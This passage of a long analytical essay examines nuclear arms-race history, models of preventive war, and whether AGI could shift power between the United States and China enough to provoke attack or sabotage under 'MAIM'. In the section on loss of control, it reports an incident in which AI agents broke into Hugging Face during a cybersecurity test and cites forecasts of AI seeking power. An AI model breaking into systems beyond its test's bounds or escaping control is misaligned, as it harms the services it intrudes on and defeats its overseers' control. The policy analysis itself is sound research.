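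The Allies did not learn this for more than two years. They had little information about the German work and, like the rival in Bas and Coe's model, had to decide what the lack of news meant. In late 1944 an American intelligence team went through the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the American bomb, once he learned that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone followed him.

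By then the project had other purposes. The bomb might end the war with Japan, and General Groves later testified that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942 he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy. Fear of Germany made the United States start earlier and work faster than it would have in peacetime. But Germany knew too little about the American project to react to it, so this was not a spiral.

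### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks, the Atomic Energy Commission was considering whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, or "Super," that could destroy 100 square miles or more, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. American scientists had pursued the idea slowly since the war because they could not see how to make it work.

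The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the members at the meeting supported such an effort. Their objection was specific to this weapon, since the same report called for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield. They saw no limit to the size of a hydrogen bomb, and six of the eight wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide."

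The six also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from trying to build a hydrogen bomb, and that the United States could retaliate against an attack just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought it could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test.

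President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and the United States never proposed the pledge. But seven months later, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible. Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, and the United States tested a device based on it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and one of the more powerful kind in November 1955.

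Historians later learned that Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb well before Truman's decision. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had attended an American conference on the Super in 1946. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have persuaded Stalin to stop, and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This evidence counts heavily against the view that Truman's decision caused the Soviet programme, and casts doubt on whether the pledge would have held.

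Herbert York, the first director of the laboratory that the United States founded in 1952 to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the country could have waited to see what the Soviet Union did. In his view, even if the United States had started in earnest only after the Soviet test of 1953, it would at worst have been slightly behind, and in the meantime it had atomic bombs of up to half a megaton. But York had the benefit of hindsight. In 1950 nobody in Washington knew how much progress the Soviet Union had made, and the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs that winter suggested that it might have made a lot.

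The first American hydrogen bombs are the clearest case of early deployment in these histories. In early 1954 the United States put a handful into its stockpile under an "emergency capability" programme, before it had tested their designs. That March it exploded a new device at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials. Fallout made people ill on nearby islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. More time might not have revealed the error, since nobody was looking for it, but the error shows how poorly the builders understood a kind of weapon they were already putting into service.

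### Missiles with several warheads

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. In December 1965, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, approved the Minuteman III missile to carry MIRVs. The United States first tested the technology in August 1968 and put the first Minuteman III on alert in August 1970, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *50th anniversary first Minuteman III placed on alert at Minot*. The usual justification was that the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow and that more warheads would get through them. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add firepower. A 1976 official history, summarised in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, adds that planners widely discussed their value for a first strike.

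Putting several warheads on each missile worried people because it gave each side more reason to strike first and to fear that the other would. Suppose that two states each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos and need two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker firing all its missiles can destroy only half of the other side's. If each carries three, the attacker can use 667 missiles to aim two warheads at every silo and keep 333 in reserve.

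American officials understood the danger in time. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, recounts that in January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons, and that McNamara warned a year later that accurate Soviet MIRVs could destroy American missiles in their silos. In 1969 the government's arms control agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles might carry 3,200 warheads by 1978. Its director, Gerard Smith, proposed that both countries stop where they were. Senator Edward Brooke asked President Nixon to seek a moratorium on tests, and the Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both sides to suspend deployment.

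Satellites and radar could detect MIRV tests, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a finished missile carried, so a ban would be easy to check only until one side had finished testing. The American military nevertheless opposed a halt, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped that MIRVs would preserve an American lead. In 1970 they offered a ban with on-site inspections that they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Their proposal would have prohibited testing, which the United States had nearly completed, but allowed production. The Soviet Union responded with a proposal to ban production and permit the tests its engineers still needed.

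The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences removed most of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them because, like the atomic bomb, they had acquired other purposes. The Soviet Union deployed its own in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970 (Arms Control Wonk, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009).

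Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy nearly all of their land-based missiles in the early 1980s. They called the years until new American missiles arrived a "window of vulnerability," although the Soviet weapons they feared were already in service, not unfinished. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) checks this fear against the papers of a senior Soviet official. American intelligence estimated that half of the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet tests, that distance was about 400 metres.

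The difference in accuracy has a large effect on the chance of destroying a silo. Suppose that a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres. If half of all warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, two warheads aimed at the same silo have an 86 per cent chance of destroying it. If half land within 400 metres, the chance is 54 per cent. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. The United States also had missiles on submarines and bombers that would have survived an attack on its silos.

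American analysts took the scale of the Soviet build-up as evidence that Moscow meant to fight and win a nuclear war. The documents suggest that Soviet planners mainly wanted weapons that could survive an American attack. They strengthened silos, developed mobile missiles and protected electronics against radiation, but did not deploy the guided warheads that would have made their missiles much more accurate. This resembles the spiral Van Evera describes, in which a state misjudges its rival's aims because it does not see that it threatens that rival. The American response included the MX and Trident II missiles and eventually President Reagan's plan for defences in space.

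But it is harder to show that American MIRVs caused the Soviet ones. The 1976 history says only that they "probably contributed" to the escalation. Podvig attributes the Soviet build-up mostly to the arms industry's inertia and the lack of anyone who could restrain it. Planners chose three new missiles largely to keep the design bureaus happy and save money on silos. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have accepted a ban, because Nixon forbade Smith to propose a general halt and the Soviet delegation did not bring up MIRVs.

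### Whether the Cold War race was action and reaction

McNamara made the most famous statement of the spiral view of the nuclear race in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that whatever either side intended, its build-up would trigger a reaction from the other, an "action-reaction phenomenon." He admitted that the United States had more missiles than it needed, because in 1961 it had feared a large Soviet force and built accordingly, but the Soviet force turned out to be small. In the same speech he announced a limited American missile defence, although he had just warned against a larger one.

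The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed this account's claim that American officials always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built too much. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 long-range forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress between 1962 and 1971 with the forces the Soviet Union actually deployed. Each forecast gave a high and a low figure. The midpoint was too high in only 2 of the 51 cases, and even the high figure exceeded the real number in only 9. For intercontinental missiles, the midpoint averaged two-thirds of the true number. Excluding missiles already in place or under construction, the Soviet Union added about three times as many as forecast.

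Wohlstetter's second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), argued that the United States had not been racing. Adjusted for inflation, its spending on strategic forces fell by about 8 per cent a year, from more than $19 billion in the peak years before 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of its weapons had also fallen by more than half from its peak. While new missiles attracted attention, the country was retiring well over a thousand bombers and most of its air defences.

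He also questioned the reasoning, since a government that expects a very large threat may decide that a response is hopeless. McNamara had opposed a full missile defence because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. A low estimate can also encourage spending. In the early 1950s the United States paid for huge air defences against bombers partly because its experts did not expect Soviet intercontinental missiles until the late 1960s.

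This evidence shows that American officials did not always overestimate Soviet forces, but it is weaker evidence against a spiral. Wohlstetter's forecasts begin in 1962, just after the "missile gap," when Americans greatly overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles and expanded their own force. His figures stop before MIRVs had their full effect. The number of American offensive warheads had already risen by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, although each was on average much less powerful. The errors then changed from underestimates to overestimates. Podvig reports that American intelligence in 1974 projected between 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, while Soviet planners were aiming for 6,200 to 6,500.

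Even when one side's spending fell, the other may still have been reacting to it. The United States built up quickly in the early 1960s and then slowed down, while the Soviet Union, which had been far behind, kept building until it caught up. Because missiles take years to design and produce, a state may be responding to decisions its rival made several years earlier. Wohlstetter himself accepted that the two sides interacted, in ways that people who had studied the process closely had called "muffled, lagged and very complex."

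The dispute matters for policy because the two sides expect different results from restraint. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, argued in 1975 that the United States should hold back some weapons and see whether the Soviet Union did the same. Harold Brown, the defence secretary in 1979, thought the record was discouraging: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021) makes a similar case against the hope that American restraint would end today's nuclear competition. The institute favours modernising American nuclear forces, but Podvig's findings support part of its argument. A state whose build-up runs on inertia may keep arming whether or not its rival does, and for the same reason, its rival would not persuade it to stop by building more weapons. In Richardson's equations, such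 a state has a small k and a large g.

### Whether arms races lead to war

In a 1979 article, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of the disputes, and 23 of those 28 led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Much of this large difference came from how Wallace counted. He split wars with many participants into pairs of states, so the two world wars supplied a large share of his cases. In 1983, Paul Diehl used a different measure of arms races and combined disputes that belonged together. Of his 86 disputes from 1816 to 1970, 12 followed a build-up on both sides. Three of those 12 (25 per cent) led to war, compared with 10 of the other 74 (14 per cent). Wallace's figures had been 82 and 4 per cent. With so few wars, the smaller gap Diehl found could easily have been chance.

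In 1997, Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement by studying great-power disputes up to the early 1990s. She found that disputes were more likely to escalate when both sides were building up their forces, but that nuclear weapons weakened this link. When she later included smaller states, she found the link before the Second World War but not clearly after it.

Even a strong correlation would not show that races cause wars. Suppose that 100 pairs of states are bitter enemies and another 100 have only minor quarrels. Of the enemy pairs, 80 race, compared with 20 of the others. Half of the enemy pairs and one in twenty of the others go to war, and racing does not change either rate. A researcher who cannot measure the enmity will find 41 wars among the 100 pairs that raced and 14 among the 100 that did not. Racing will look almost three times as dangerous as not racing, although it has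 no effect in this example.

Two later studies tried to take enmity into account. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) looked only at states that already saw each other as rivals between 1816 and 1993, including those that had no dispute. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Earlier work drew on lists of disputes, so it would have missed any arms race that deterred a state from starting one. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) found that races were dangerous mainly between long-standing rivals, especially late in the rivalry.

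These results make it less likely that hostility alone explains both races and wars, since races are still associated with war among states that are already hostile. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and their hostility changes over time. Governments also arm because they expect a war, as Britain and France did in the late 1930s. Spending statistics cannot distinguish this from a spiral, because in both cases two states arm quickly and then fight.

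The average may also hide opposite effects. Arlt describes a model by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator in which an arms race can lead to either war or peace. War becomes possible when a build-up gives one state enough missiles to attack while keeping its own casualties acceptable. If both sides keep building, each may again have enough to deter the other. Brito and Intriligator conclude that better weapons are more dangerous than more weapons, because a state needs a larger force to deter an opponent with superior technology. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued the opposite in 1958, because a race in numbers puts more strain on each country and more often produces a clear winner.

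## Whether advanced AI would shift power enough to provoke an attack

In Powell's model, no shift in power (Δ), however large, makes very patient states fight if war would destroy half or more of the prize. The United States and China lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could easily destroy that much. But the model assumes that a later war would be as destructive as a war now, which would be wrong if AI could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation.

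In the earlier example, the rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning now, and the territory is worth 10 over all rounds. Suppose that from the second round the rising state will be certain to win without any damage to the territory. It can then demand all of it, so if the declining state waits, it gets at most 1, the territory's value in the first round. Even if a war now would destroy four-fifths of the territory's value, fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4 to the declining state, so it attacks. It prefers to wait only if war would destroy more than about 86 per cent of the value. Much of the dispute over AI and preventive war is therefore about whether nuclear deterrence would survive.

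### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technology and other strengths sufficient for "complete world domination." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence could provide one. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he predicts a century of military progress in less than ten years. He expects swarms of autonomous drones, impenetrable missile defences, weapons a thousand times as destructive as today's, and hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces.

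Better drones would raise their owner's chance of winning a war, which increases Δ. A perfect missile defence would also make the war much less damaging for its owner, as in the example above. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are among those who fear such a defence. AI might have the same effect by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them all.

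A country might also pull ahead through economic growth. Aschenbrenner thinks economies could plausibly grow by tens of per cent a year once robots can do all physical work. If two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that a country could outgrow its rivals without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Rivals would find it hard to deter this by threatening to attack, because few governments would give up that much wealth to avoid an attack.

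### How fast a lead could grow

The case for a decisive advantage depends on AI helping to build better AI. Suppose the leading country's AI takes a year to double in ability, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings take about four and a half years. If improvements instead become harder to find, so that each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, ten doublings take 26 years.

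Now suppose that a rival follows the same path one year behind. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, its AI is 26 times as capable as the rival's in the first case, but only 13 per cent more capable in the second. The same one-year lead could therefore produce a very large Δ or almost none. (Nobody has an agreed unit for AI ability, so real leads are harder to measure than this.)

Rendall and colleagues think the first case may already be beginning, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least a 50% chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but forecasts have since moved much earlier, and many researchers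 now expect AGI within a decade. AI's role in engineering is better evidence than the survey, because the experts were guessing about systems very different from those they knew. However, faster programming does not speed up physical production, such as shipbuilding, by the same amount.

A rival that waits for clear evidence may have little time left to act. When each doubling is faster than the last, the final five of the ten doublings take only 13 months. In Bas and Coe's terms, the chance of success in the coming year could rise from too low to justify an attack to very high before the rival could reconsider.

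### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon, whose work began much of this theory, thinks AGI is unlikely to give any country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he uses the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has not been able to stop it from developing its own arsenal. A country that AGI had made enormously rich would have the same difficulty coercing a nuclear power.

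Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose each side would lose 100 in such a war. A state that would lose 50 by backing down should accept up to a 50 per cent risk of war, while one that would lose 20 should accept no more than 20 per cent. The first state should therefore get its way, however large the other's economy is. If Fearon is right, economic growth adds little to Δ when a nuclear power's vital interests are at stake.

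To win this kind of contest outright, a country would have to destroy the other side's weapons before they could be used. Suppose there are 100 targets, including submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. If AI gives the attacker a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, which still leaves a one in ten chance of retaliation. If the chance for each is really 99 per cent, the overall chance of success is only 37 per cent. No country can rehearse such an attack on a real opponent, so its leaders could not know which figure was right, and Fearon doubts that they could find out by using AGI.

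A cyberattack could avoid this problem by disabling the whole command system at once. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

The defender can also respond by disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, using printed code tables, building decoys and randomising its missiles' routes. If AI made the oceans transparent, the defender could move its submarines to large lakes. If missile defence became perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the other country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defences. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare similarly, by developing ways to counter an opponent's rapidly changing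 AI-enabled forces.

Some of these measures would protect deterrence but make accidents more likely. A bomb hidden in a foreign port could go off by mistake, and a missile that needs no contact after launch cannot be called back. Fearon admits that restoring deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive.

The defender also has to respond in time, and Fearon thinks it usually could, because ideas take a long time to become weapons that an army can use. A brilliant plan for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained operators and thousands of decisions that people and organisations disagree about. He concludes that the danger of another country reaching AGI first does not justify an all-out arms race or an attack. A slow shift leaves the builder exposed for longer, but it gives the rival time to reduce Δ without fighting.

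Fearon's argument is strongest for the home territory of nuclear powers. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. He guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war overall, because attackers have to cross open ground under fire. But a country that could clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks might have a large advantage for a while. AI could cause a large shift in power over Taiwan even if nobody could safely attack the United States or China. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives both countries another reason to fight over it.

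### Arguing about something nobody can imagine

Whenever someone proposes a limit on what superintelligence could do, others can reply that something clever enough would find a way around it. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He admits that he does not know what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he argues that racing to build one would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with it. In his view, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary.

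Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. This is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that people could lose control of superintelligence. Fearon does not really deny that possibility, since he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right.

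The reply is weaker on disarming strikes. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason to be less sure of Fearon's conclusion, but not to believe the opposite, and it doesn't address his points about untestable plans and cheap countermeasures. It is also imperfect because a nuclear power, unlike gorillas, can destroy its opponent's cities.

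A possible loss of control would give states a different reason to attack. In Powell's model, power that one state loses goes to the other. If an AI escaped everyone's control, both states would lose, and a builder that understood this would want to stop development even without an attack. War would therefore be likely only if the two governments disagreed about the danger, which they may well do, since experts disagree. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Governments can now see such behaviour for themselves, though it falls far short of a takeover.

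### From capability to power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country more powerful. The system would have to do specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. CNAS describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and effects on domestic politics. Loss of control or political upheaval could leave the country that built AGI weaker than before.

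*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the owner of an AGI system could keep control of it and still cause a catastrophe by misusing it, or provoke a preventive war. A government that wants to avoid disasters harmful to its own country therefore cannot use all the power that AGI might in theory provide. A rival considering an attack should care about the power the owner could actually use, which may be much smaller.

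CNAS also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then one has it, and finally both do. CNAS warns that these phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. Israel could bomb the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they could supply a weapon, but a government watching a rival's AI improve month by month might never see an obvious last chance to attack.

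This uncertainty also makes it harder to agree on who would win a war. Even tests of AI capabilities are often inaccurate. Rendall and colleagues worry that both sides could expect to win, which is the problem of private information that Fearon described in 1995. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. Fearon thinks the same uncertainty might also discourage war, because a leader who cannot be sure that an army's systems will work has less reason to start one. Both effects are plausible, but the danger is greater when leaders do not suspect that anything is wrong.

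### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025) study preventive war over AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that rapid technical progress continues and ask what would follow politically. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less attractive, then apply them to AGI through three scenarios in which pressure to attack could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison for preventive attacks, which might stop short of war.

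One possible reason for the difference, based on Powell's model, is that governments can only guess what AGI will do before anyone has it. Suppose a very patient state sees a one in four chance that a rival's AGI would shift power by 0.6, and otherwise expects no shift. The expected shift is 0.15. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the state attacks only if the expected shift exceeds 0.25, so it does not attack. Now suppose the state builds AGI first and learns that it does shift power by 0.6. If a rival is about to catch up and erase this advantage, the shift is well above the threshold and the state attacks.

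A state with a temporary monopoly is also the declining state, so it has a reason to fight before its rival catches up. It might expect to suffer less in a war, at least while the monopoly lasts.

The best historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Burdette and Demelash's comparison could still be right, because American officials misjudged how soon the monopoly would end and were not sure they could win. But the case is a reason not to assume that a monopoly is enough to cause a war.

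China and the United States both have nuclear weapons now, unlike the Soviet Union in those years. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to stop the programme, and many leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. But leaders who would never choose certain nuclear war sometimes accept a risk of it, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's best AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

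### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a government could still attack because it disagreed with him. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the actual rate of progress and effects of AGI matter less for deterrence than what leaders expect them to be.

Suppose a government values its present position at 100. It would lose 60 if a rival's AGI gave the rival a decisive advantage, and 5 if it did not. An attack on the rival's data centres has an even chance of stopping the programme, but also a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in which the government would lose everything. Attacking is then the better choice if the government thinks AGI has more than about a 24 per cent chance of being decisive. If the risk of nuclear war is 30 per cent, the threshold rises to about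 75 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent, attacking is the worse choice even if the government is certain that AGI would be decisive. A government whose estimate of AGI's chance of being decisive was far too high would still attack, because nobody would know the truth until later.

Mueller thinks deterrence would usually hold. Many states hate each other, but few go to war, and leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large. He sees more danger in small or secret attacks, which look less risky, and in desperation. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they expected to lose a decisive race.

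He therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. This advice is hard to follow because AI companies have much more influence over the public's expectations than the government does, and bold predictions help them raise money. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), for example, warns that AI will soon be powerful enough "to alter the balance of power among nations." The government has not tried hard to lower expectations either. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

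Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes a dilemma in which telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them seems reckless. If the predictions are right, a government that has not heard them may fail to protect its nuclear forces in time. Warnings about AGI would be less dangerous if they came with an explanation of how a government could respond without going to war.

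China's beliefs currently matter most, because the United States leads in the most advanced models and so China would be the state with a reason to attack. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and instead want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, from chips to applications. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees, citing local AGI programmes that began in 2020 and a national plan of August 2025 that included targets linked to AGI. It argues that Beijing sees breakthroughs and widespread use as supporting each other.

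CNAS's intermediate position seems the most reasonable. It holds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. A government that thinks power comes mainly from using AI throughout the economy has less to fear from a rival that reaches AGI first. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might even be content to let the Americans win, in the hope of copying the technology and putting it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

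American policy has been inconsistent. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, but the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. A government sure that AGI would let China dominate the world would hardly help China build it. Rendall and colleagues take the chip sales as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that "US-associated actors" have created almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They warn that China may start to race if it comes to believe the story.

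Spending on data centres does not show how long an American lead would last. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A separate RAND report covers when an early lead in AGI would become lasting economic dominance. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants imagined China reaching AGI first and wanted the American government to be able to judge quickly whether such a lead would last. A reliable way to judge this could keep a government from overreacting, but if it showed that the lead would last, it would also remove one of the main reasons to wait.

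## Whether threats to sabotage AI projects slow a race or speed it up

A government that expects a rival's lead in AI to last could try to disable the rival's project, or threaten to, without starting a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will make this threat against one another, and that it could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

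### What MAIM threatens

Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage any rival project that might dominate everyone else or escape its makers' control. The state would begin with covert interference and could go on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Climbing this "escalation ladder" one step at a time gives the rival a chance to stop. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion" (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*), in which AI systems do AI research with no human help.

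They think states can already carry out the threat. The leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the companies need to stay competitive.

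Unlike a nuclear power, which retaliates after an attack, a state practising MAIM acts before its rival's system is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, although by Levy's distinction it is preventive. In September 2025 they compared it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison looks less persuasive now that inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

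MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, whether or not anyone has a theory about it. It is also advice to governments on making this sabotage less likely to end in war, by telling each other what would provoke them, accepting inspections, and not protecting their data centres so heavily that only a major attack could stop the work.

### How likely the prediction is to come true

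*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, assumes that the United States is ahead and estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American work by at least six months and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 per cent.

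Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But the second step already includes the delay, so on these figures the chance of a delay is 42 per cent. The remaining 17 percentage points are cases in which China attacks and the United States carries on anyway, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

The estimates also depend on each other, as Delaney points out. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. And if the United States expects that China will attack and that it will then back down itself, it may do better not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

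### Fear of being dominated

A state that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that China was only about six months behind in 2025 and could very likely steal an American model. Defenders of MAIM answer that a six-month gap could become huge once AI speeds up research. One of them, replying to the article, adds that theft is itself a mild form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. If so, poor security at American companies may make an attack less likely. But China has fewer chips to run a stolen model on, which would limit the benefit.

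Russia could be more dangerous here than China. It has little prospect of competing in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development.

Leaders must also believe that superintelligence is coming. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no government faces a single moment of defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when much less is at stake. They are surely right about preparations, but ordering an attack requires much more conviction than planning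 one.

### Seeing the danger in time

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its main weakness is the trigger for an attack. AI's contribution to AI research grows gradually, so a builder can move ahead in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A foreign government has to judge this progress from outside, and even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a finished model more capable by improving the software around it.

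Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are dangerous, and a state's spies recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but mistake 10 per cent of the ordinary ones for dangerous. They will report 28 projects as dangerous, and 19 of those will be ordinary.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will force rivals to accept inspections, which would make such mistakes rarer. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could make a different threat to get inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states resist. It could also treat a refusal, which is easy to see, as proof of guilt. But a state with nothing to hide may still refuse, as Saddam Hussein showed when he obstructed inspectors despite having no nuclear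 programme.

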